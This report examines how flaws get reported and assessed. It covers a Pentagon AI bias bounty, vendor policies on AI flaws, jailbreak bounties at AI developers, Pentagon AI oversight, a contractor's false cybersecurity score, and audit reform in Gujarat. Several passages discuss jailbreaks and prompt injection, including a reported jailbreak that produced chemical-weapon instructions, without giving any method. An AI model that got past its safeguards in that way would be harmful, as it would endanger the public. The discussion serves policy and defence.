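The total averages about four findings per participant, but it is a poor measure of how often the models failed, because that depends on the number of conversations. With no more than one finding per conversation, the failure rate would be 40 per cent if participants held 2,000 conversations and 1 per cent if they held 80,000. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but would not share much more.

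Demographic bias takes many runs to establish. If a chatbot recommends a specialist for 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women with identical symptoms, a tester would need nearly 400 runs for each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A clinician who changes one patient's sex and gets different advice has a result worth investigating, but has not yet shown bias.

The spokesperson also declined to name the models, saying the organisers had masked their identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it no longer applied once the test was over. A military hospital considering one of the three models could not tell from the announcement how well that model had done.

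The choice of testers was sensible because a clinician can notice that an allergy has been left out when a hacker would overlook it. The participants might also have to use such a system one day, which gave them a reason to report flaws even without pay.

Matthew Johnson, who led the programme, said in a statement quoted by Healthcare IT News that the exercise would generate "a mass of testing data" while military use was still experimental. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets (standard test cases) for judging future vendors. It also planned to write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises.

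Benchmarks could make the findings useful even if nobody repaired the three models, because a company that wants a military contract would have to avoid the same errors. The Pentagon would need to keep some test cases secret, or companies could train their models to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Which AI flaws companies accept

Most AI companies have no rules specifically for AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. They found that 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent ran an unpaid disclosure programme, 8 per cent gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36 per cent had no public channel. Only 18 per cent of all vendors mentioned AI flaws.

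The researchers classed 17 per cent of vendors as "proactive", because they explained how to report AI flaws, and 44 per cent as "silent". They called the remaining 39 per cent, or 103 vendors, "restrictive". That label suggests more hostility than the study found, since 96 had no channel for reports of any kind and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Silent vendors may still accept AI reports in practice. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed AI vulnerabilities although its policy did not mention them.

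Where vendors did mention a type of AI flaw, they were more willing to accept some types than others:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
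| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a bounty works best when a reviewer can tell whether someone crossed a clear boundary. If an attacker obtains another customer's data, it hardly matters whether the fault was in ordinary code or in a model. Piao and colleagues use this to argue that existing policies already cover many AI vulnerabilities. Their argument does not help with a false medical summary that the system produced without being attacked.

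Eight vendors said they excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrated impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, and five because reporters could not reproduce it reliably. Meta excluded results that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Such a rule saves reviewers from investigating chance results, but it could also exclude reports that the note-summarising model omits an allergy in 2 per cent of runs. A fairer rule would accept a failure that exceeds a stated rate over a stated number of runs.

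OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for a bounty because nobody can fix them one at a time. This is reasonable for hallucinations, since any user can find one and the company already knows they happen, so paying for each example would reveal little. But a hallucination that recurs in one medical task is more useful to know about, and excluding all hallucinations discourages people from reporting it.

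The exclusions also cover many publicly reported incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents that Piao and colleagues took from a public database, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies on news stories and public submissions, so it probably under-represents technical vulnerabilities that companies fix quietly.

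Payment was less of an obstacle. The study found 33 bounties with public reward terms for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional vulnerability. Higher pay would probably attract skilled testers to a target, as Google's experience suggests, but it would not clarify which findings count as valid.

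### Bounties for jailbreaks

Some developers have since opened narrower channels. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that, among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has an unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model.

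| Channel | Who may report | Payment | Confidentiality | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications | OpenAI grades by unpublished criteria |
| Anthropic, weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair | Anthropic grades by unpublished criteria |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | No | Reporter may publish once timing is agreed, and may tell other affected developers | Anthropic and partners have published a framework |

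Testers therefore have to choose between payment with secrecy and freedom to publish without payment, and the second option exists only for cyber jailbreaks. Testers who are rejected from the weapons bounties, or who will not sign the agreement, have no safe official way to report a weapons jailbreak. Testing for harmful answers can also breach a developer's terms of use, and safe-harbour promises may not apply if the disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

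Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google offers a feedback button, but users can't describe their method and get no confirmation of receipt. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but testers who hear nothing more have less reason to report another jailbreak.

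### Developers as judges of their own flaws

The severity grade a developer gives a report can affect both the reward and how urgently the flaw is fixed. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside red teams, so it would embarrass them to give a high grade to a jailbreak that works on many kinds of harmful request. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that even with established testers, developers listen but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to fix them.

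Developers may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. Officials who avoid testing their weapons have a similar incentive. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, but later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that the company was concerned about liability, but it isn't evidence that the company graded any report too low.

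The complaint that developers underrate reports rests on developers' incentives and the experience of two testers, who did not count how many reports had been underrated. Outsiders would struggle to count them while the grading criteria and the reports remain secret. Testers have an incentive to exaggerate when a higher grade brings more money or attention. They may also not know whether a model's weapon instructions would work, or which other safeguards, such as account monitoring, would stop a real attacker.

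Because both sides have an interest in the grade, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with a senior manager's approval, and would include the decision in published statistics. Piao and colleagues found that four of the nine vendors that most actively welcomed AI reports, Microsoft among the four, already had AI-specific severity criteria. Such criteria make it harder to understate a flaw's severity, although the vendor still applies them.

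In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to grade reports, warn every affected developer and pay industry-funded bounties. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs of software vulnerabilities between companies since 1988. An AI equivalent would need protection from its funders' influence, like any auditor paid by its clients. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT centre's process, but developers can still choose not to engage.

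### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some reports secret. A jailbreak that elicits weapons information could help a terrorist if it is published before the developer fixes it, and the model's answers may remain dangerous after the fix because readers will still know them. A partial fix also leaves a risk, since a method that still works once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries. Developers may therefore need more than the few months of secrecy that software companies traditionally received.

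Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks, and if so, a fixed deadline for publishing every detail would be a mistake.

But the agreements restrict more than dangerous details. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids testers from disclosing resolved jailbreaks without consent, and neither company's agreement clearly lets a tester warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow testers to describe a flaw in general terms after it is repaired or a set period passes. They would also exempt reports to governments and other affected developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such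 information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though the public cannot see how much they share.

Anthropic's more open cyber channel shows that a developer can accept looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. The subject matter could also explain it, since software owners can patch a vulnerability that a model helped to find, while instructions for a weapon stay useful. That would justify keeping the instructions secret, but it would not justify preventing a tester from privately warning another developer.

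### Who in the Pentagon could act on a report

Someone who finds a flaw in a military AI system needs an office that can confirm it, restrict the system's use, get it repaired and warn other users. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its "responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 efforts listed in a 2022 plan to carry out the policy were still incomplete in April 2026.

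The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which oversaw the bias bounty, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The military services and defence agencies do much of the work, but three people could not check many reports that each required hundreds of runs.

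GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. These six may be the more careful teams, since a team that never looked for risks would have none to report. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more strongly, saying that none of the requirements matched.

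Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. This is worrying because a short test can easily miss a failure that occurs in 2 per cent of runs, so that it appears only in use. Ten projects, some at an early stage, cannot represent all 378, and the answers came from people involved in the work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction.

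The part of the department that owns the system is best placed to restrict its use. But its project team may also bear the delay, and would then have the same reason to discount a report that weapon programmes had to discount their cyber tests. The DoD Cyber Crime Center already receives outsiders' reports, but its programme covers vulnerabilities in public systems and was not designed to assess a medical summary. DOT&E can tell Congress about a flaw, but it has lost staff and oversees only the programmes on its list.

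The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department can discuss such problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

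Responsibility at the top was also unclear. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that delays in issuing AI policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the department's Chief Information Office. In August 2025 the Pentagon made the CDAO report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary of Defense. A warning from the CDAO now has to go through the Under Secretary, whose main job is to develop technology, before it reaches the Deputy Secretary.

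In January 2026 Hegseth said in a speech that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay can lead to deaths in a war, but an official who heard the speech might conclude that a flaw report would be unwelcome if it slowed an AI project.

The Pentagon could name someone to receive reports for each AI project, and require that person to reply by a deadline and send a copy of each report to a central office. That office, which would need more than three people, could warn other users of the same model and repeat the trials if the project team disputed the result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already urged agencies in April to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Doing so would also help one buyer learn of flaws that another had found.

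The Pentagon agreed with GAO's October recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to order the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for which AI work.

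## Contractors and departments that grade their own security

The project teams that answered GAO's questions about military AI were describing their own work. The Pentagon also relies on suppliers to describe the security of their own computer networks, which hold drawings, specifications and other sensitive but unclassified information. It has about 200,000 suppliers, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Since November 2020, those that handle such information have had to report a security score, which they usually calculate themselves.

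### How the score works, and why a high one pays

The score covers 110 requirements in Special Publication 800-171, a standard written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. They include multi-factor authentication, limits on what each user can access, activity logs and prompt patching. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the requirement affects security, according to Secureframe's *DoD Assessment Methodology*. Contractors rarely get partial credit for a requirement they have only partly met. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a company that meets none of the requirements scores −203. A company that misses ten can score anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on which ones it missed.

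A company needs a score less than about three years old to win a contract involving this information, but it does not need a good one. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tells suppliers that they do not need a perfect score. A high score still helps a company win work, because contracting officers consider it when awarding contracts and large contractors weigh a firm's security when choosing subcontractors, according to Derek Kernus, who sells compliance services, in ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC*.

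Under newer rules, a self-assessment at the middle level of the Pentagon's certification scheme must score at least 88 to earn even "conditional" status, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. A company whose true score is 85 could reach 88 by misreporting one three-point requirement, so inspectors looking for false scores might start with those at or just above 88.

A contractor is hurt by honestly deducting points from its own security score, while much of the harm from a false score falls on the Pentagon, whose information may leak. DLA's *Cybersecurity Resources*, a page for suppliers to the Defense Logistics Agency, warns them to be ready to admit government assessors. The risk of a visit gives them some reason to be honest, but the government has never had enough assessors to visit more than a small share of 200,000 companies.

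### MORSECORP's 104

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contracts with the Army and the Air Force. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), the company accepted responsibility for the facts about its score. Kevin Berich, who brought the case, was the company's head of security, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
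| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires a consultant to look for gaps |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant tells it that its score is −142 |
| 19 January 2023 | Berich sues on the government's behalf |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's security |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP reports a new score of 57 |
| October 2023 | It reports 82 |
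| May 2024 | It reports 110 |
| March 2025 | The Justice Department announces a $4.6 million settlement |

The company reported a score of 104, claiming to have lost only six points, but the consultant deducted 252. The consultant found about 22 per cent of the requirements in place, or roughly 24 of the 110, so the company lost an average of just under three points for each of the other 86. That is close to the average weight of a requirement, so the percentage and the deduction are consistent.

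A score of −142 may exaggerate how poorly the network was defended. MORSECORP lost points for some requirements it had partly met, and 28 of the 72 repair plans the consultant proposed concerned only documentation. But the other 44 involved technical work. The company admitted that some of the missing safeguards could have let an intruder exploit the network significantly or steal defence information, though the agreement does not allege that anyone did.

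The agreement also does not establish whether anyone at the company knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. That question matters less after July 2022, because by then MORSECORP had a professional's finding that its score was far too high, yet it left 104 in place for another 323 days. It posted the correction 98 days after the subpoena. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, drew attention to this sequence in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

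Half of the $4.6 million was restitution. Berich received 18.5 per cent of the total, or $851,000, which left the government with about $3.75 million. That was about $1.45 million more than the restitution, before subtracting what the government spent on the investigation. The company also paid $198,616 towards Berich's legal costs.

The $4.6 million settlement covers more than the false score. It includes invoices going back to January 2018, three years before MORSECORP reported 104. It also concerns the company's use of an outside e-mail host without checking that the host met federal security standards, and its lack of a proper written security plan until 2021. Still, Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first settlement of its type based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider produced a lower one. Other contractors could learn from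 it that ignoring an unwelcome report from a consultant is dangerous.

### The False Claims Act, step by step

The government brought its case under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the American Civil War to target suppliers who cheated the Union Army. A claim is a request for government money, such as an invoice. Even if a contractor has done all the work it billed for, the claim can still be false if the contractor knows it has not met the contract's security terms and those terms matter to the government's decision to pay.

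The law counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, which makes it harder to avoid liability by never testing. A chief executive who forbids an assessment because he expects a bad result may still be liable. But prosecutors would have to show why he forbade it, and ordinary carelessness does not count as knowledge.

A private person who knows of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf. The person files the complaint under seal, so the defendant may not learn of it while the government investigates. The government can then take over the case or leave the person to pursue it alone. If the case succeeds, the person receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, according to *Our Successes* by Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich.

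A losing defendant can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the defendant told the government everything it knew within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperated fully and came forward before any legal action began. The Justice Department may also accept less in a settlement. MORSECORP paid twice the restitution, although it corrected its score only after the subpoena.

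### A contractor that discovers its score is wrong

To apply the reporting model, suppose that a contractor learns its score is too high and that correcting it would lose the contractor $1 million of business. If it stays silent, its further invoices will cost the government another $1 million. The chance of discovery, p, is 0.1 if nobody on the staff is likely to sue and 0.4 if somebody might. In the first two rows below, the original score was an honest mistake, so the contractor owes nothing for earlier invoices. In the last two, the score was a lie that had already cost the government $2 million. The amounts are illustrative and ignore the penalty per claim.

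| Original score | Likely whistleblower? | Cost of coming forward ($m) | Cost if caught ($m) | p | Expected cost of silence ($m) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No | 1 | 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Silence |
| Mistake | Yes | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Correct it |
| Lie | No | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 | 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Silence |
| Lie | Yes | 5 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | Silence |

The risk of a whistleblower is enough to make the honest contractor correct its mistake. The dishonest contractor stays silent even with a whistleblower on the staff, because it would have to pay double damages if it came forward and the chance of discovery is still below one half. If the Justice Department settled for the $2 million loss alone, coming forward would cost $3 million and the dishonest contractor would do it. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's suspicion that legal systems often reduce penalties too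 little for those who report themselves. But a larger reduction would also make the original lie less risky.

Managers also have to realise that an insider might report them. At MORSECORP, Berich ran the security department, and he sued almost six months after the consultant's finding. The company could have corrected its score at any time during those months. Berich's share could reward him for suing, but it gave managers no reason to correct the score if they did not expect the lawsuit.

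Reporting a flaw is less attractive to an employee than the $851,000 award suggests. Berich waited 26 months for a settlement he could not count on. A 30 per cent chance of the same award is worth about $255,000 on average, before allowing for retaliation or a damaged career. Someone earning $150,000 a year would lose more than that in two years out of work.

Whistleblowers receive much less in smaller cases. When the manufacturer Swiss Automation settled similar allegations, a former quality-control manager received $65,000, according to Mondaq. That was about 15 per cent of the settlement, which must therefore have been a little over $400,000. In a much larger case, according to Alston & Bird, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net agreed in February 2025 to pay $11,253,400 over cybersecurity allegations that they denied. At the legal minimum of 15 per cent, a whistleblower's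 share of a settlement that large would be almost $1.7 million.

The reward therefore depends on how much money the government can recover, which may have little to do with how much harm the poor security could cause. A small workshop with the drawings for a missile part could do great harm by leaking them, yet an employee who exposed its false score might earn less than a year's salary. Such settlements also do little to help other firms fix their networks. The Swiss Automation settlement did not say which safeguards were missing, so other manufacturers could not use it to check for the same flaw.

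### From self-assessment to certification

The Pentagon had reason to doubt self-assessments before the MORSECORP case. Its inspector general found in 2019 that suppliers did not consistently follow the security rules. In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), intended to make many suppliers prove to an outsider that they did. After companies objected to its complexity and cost, the Pentagon reduced five levels to three and let more suppliers assess themselves. The original plan for each level was as follows:

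| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information unrelated to defence | 110 | The supplier, every three years |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information related to defence | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
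| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110 plus 24 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, a company must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements. If its security lapses after the assessment, a knowingly false affirmation can be the basis for a False Claims Act case.

Contract rules took effect on 10 November 2025, starting a four-phase rollout. Phase 1 required self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Outside certification at Level 2 was to follow in November 2026, Level 3 certification in 2027, and the full programme in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

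The Pentagon called off the second phase four months before it was due. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published on 13 July under the Pentagon's new name, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force had 60 days to review the programme. The Pentagon said it would rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

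The accompanying instructions went further than the announcement suggested. They barred officials from requiring new outside assessments at Level 2 or Level 3 and directed them to remove existing requirements from invitations to bid and, over time, from contracts, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program*. The pause therefore covered suppliers that handle the most sensitive unclassified information, although the Pentagon had justified it mainly by the burden on small and new firms.

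### The objections on cost and capacity

The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Spread over three years, the highest figure comes to about $39,000 a year. A large contractor would hardly notice that expense, but a workshop with ten employees might, and small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the suppliers.

Most of the expense that companies complain about comes before the assessment, when they buy software, hire specialists and write policies. But contractors have had to meet the NIST standard since the end of 2017, with or without certification. A company that truthfully reported a score of 110 has already done most of this work. If a company with that score says certification would require years of expensive repairs, the score was probably wrong.

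That argument does not answer complaints about the paperwork. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the private assessors, had to pass an assessment itself and described much of the documentation as out of proportion to its security value. It also paid for a practice assessment before the official one. The organisation has an interest in certification continuing, so its criticism of the paperwork is more credible than its praise for the programme.

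It also wrote that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the later outside assessments, because security staff know that their superiors may read every admitted gap as a failure of performance. The people who work out the score are thus in a similar position to the Army officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed, and they may produce a flattering score even if the chief executive wants an honest one.

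The shortage of assessors could be a bigger obstacle than the price. The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms authorised to do assessments. It also counted about 2,000 contractors that had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, or about 1,300 a year. If one supplier in ten needed a certificate, keeping 20,000 certificates current would take nearly 6,700 assessments a year, about five times the past rate. That rate understates capacity, because assessors could have done more if contractors had been obliged to hire them. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

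GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if there were too few. Officials said leaders could waive the requirement, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. The Pentagon agreed to study such risks. Four months later, it suspended the requirement for everyone.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports a different criticism from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who said the programme should be more dynamic and rely less on checks at a single point in time. She is right that a network can change a lot in three years. MORSECORP's score rose by 252 points in 22 months, and a neglected network could presumably decline just as quickly. But a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, and nobody checks the result.

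### Where certification stands

Davies said that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments and that over half supported the pause. Companies that would have had to pay for certification had the strongest reason to respond, so the majority is weak evidence about whether certification improves security. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, published the request, in which the Pentagon sought ways of "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities". This suggests that officials were already considering a larger role for self-assessment.

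The Pentagon wrote the pause into its formal rules on 3 September, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, and the original start date of 10 November then passed. As of December 2026, Level 1 and Level 2 suppliers can therefore satisfy the Pentagon by assessing themselves, whatever the original plan required. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

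Some contractors still hire outsiders to assess their security. Brillient (2026), a technology contractor, announced a Level 2 certificate on 23 November and advertised it as proof for customers. In a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78.2 per cent of contractors said they were continuing towards certification or already had it. Redspin profits from certification, and contractors who had lost interest may have ignored its survey. But only 23.3 per cent of the large contractors that answered said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, so a subcontractor may still need a certificate to keep its customer.

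For everyone else, deterrence depends largely on the False Claims Act. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that a signed affirmation is a statement to the government, which makes accurate self-assessment more important during the pause. The Cyber AB argues that the threat of lawsuits has already failed to produce honest scores. The inspector general's finding gives this claim some support, although it predates the requirement to report a score. Nobody has published a comparison of self-assessed and independently assessed scores for a random sample of suppliers, which would show how common errors like MORSECORP's are.

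### GovAssure in the United Kingdom

Britain has applied outside review to government departments, which largely assessed their own cyber security until 2023. A department doesn't win contracts by scoring well, but a low score may embarrass its leaders or bring extra scrutiny. Suing it for triple damages would also achieve little, because one public body would be paying another.

Under GovAssure, which the Cabinet Office launched in April 2023, departments still assess their own critical systems first, using a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. Independent reviewers then examine the evidence. The process uses what departments know about their own systems and also records where the reviewers disagreed. The Cabinet Office could publish the average gap between the two assessments, without naming any system, to show how optimistic departments tend to be.

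In January 2025, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, reported that independent reviews of 58 critical systems in 2023–24 had found significant gaps, including basic safeguards at a low level of maturity. The reviewers found these serious weaknesses in systems that departments had been running and assessing for years. This does not prove that the earlier self-assessments were dishonest, because the standard had also changed.

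The NAO also found that departments were using at least 228 outdated ("legacy") systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were. A review of 58 systems, even an honest one, cannot show how vulnerable all of them are. The list of systems to be reviewed also needs checking, because a department could otherwise protect its reputation by leaving out the worst ones. GovAssure can reveal a weakness without providing the money or staff to fix it.

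### Which claims about AI can be false

MORSECORP's score was easy to challenge because a second assessor could check the same 110 requirements and compare the totals. Sellers of AI systems often make claims that nobody could test this way. A buyer who wants to hold a developer to such claims would have to rewrite them in testable form before signing the contract.

| Vague claim | Claim that could prove false |
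|---|---|
| "The model is highly accurate" | Version 4.2 misread no more than 1 per cent of a named set of 1,000 radar images |
| "We test rigorously" | A named outside team had two weeks' access to the version now in use |
| "Humans remain in control" | The software cannot send a target to a weapon without an operator's recorded approval |
| "We know of no serious problems" | The attached list contains every failure of a stated severity found in testing |

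The claims about access, approval and known failures can be checked against records or by inspecting the software. Checking the error rate takes many trials, as with the medical summaries that left out an allergy. Suppose a developer claims a 1 per cent error rate and the buyer measures 2 per cent on fresh images of the same type. If the buyer ran 100 trials, a model with a true error rate of 1 per cent would do at least that badly about 26 per cent of the time. With 1,000 trials, that falls to about 0.3 per cent, and the buyer would have good grounds to reject the claim.

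Even then, the buyer would have shown only that the claim was wrong, not that the developer knew it was. The best evidence of knowledge would be the developer's own test logs, just as the consultant's report was the most damaging evidence against MORSECORP. A contract could require the developer to keep those logs and let the buyer read them. Without that term, a developer might stop testing once it had a result it liked.

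The contract should also specify when a claim expires. MORSECORP got into trouble for leaving an old score in place after learning of a much lower one, and an AI developer could do the same by changing its model but still quoting tests of the previous version. The contract could require the developer to repeat the test after each change and to tell the buyer within a fixed number of days if the result falls below the promised level.

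## Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a contract requires an outside team to test an AI model but lets the developer hire that team, the developer can replace auditors who report bad news. Suppose an audit is worth $1 million a year, and a lenient auditor can expect to keep the client for five years while a strict one loses it after the first. Being strict then costs the auditor $4 million in fees, so it has a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. The loss grows if other developers hear about the strict auditor and avoid it too.

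The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories were randomly assigned to the new rules, so the study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparisons available for bug bounties.

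### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules required audit teams to include members with relevant degrees and to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report.

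Even so, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board gave them little more than a formal review. The low prices also suggested that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At that price, the auditor had probably not taken all the measurements.

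### What changed for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new audit rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old rules.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, a flat 45,000 rupees |
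| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20% chance of an unannounced back-check |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from an engineering college did each back-check by measuring the same pollutants at the same place, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants, so they could not win business by being lenient. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which visits would be checked.

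The bonus in the second year depended on how far an auditor's readings were from the back-checks. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of all back-check readings, a measure of their spread. They then averaged the scores. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

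### How auditors and plants responded

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some ordinary plants, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that range. An invented reading just below the limit avoids a penalty and may attract less suspicion than a very low one.

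In back-checks across all pollutants, 56 per cent of readings at ordinary plants were within the limits, while auditors reported about 85 per cent. Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29 per cent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. Chance variation in pollution from week to week should not make the auditors' readings lower overall.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance less often at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore did not come merely from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting persisted at reformed plants, where auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in back-checks.

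About six months after the last audit visits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the ordinary ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

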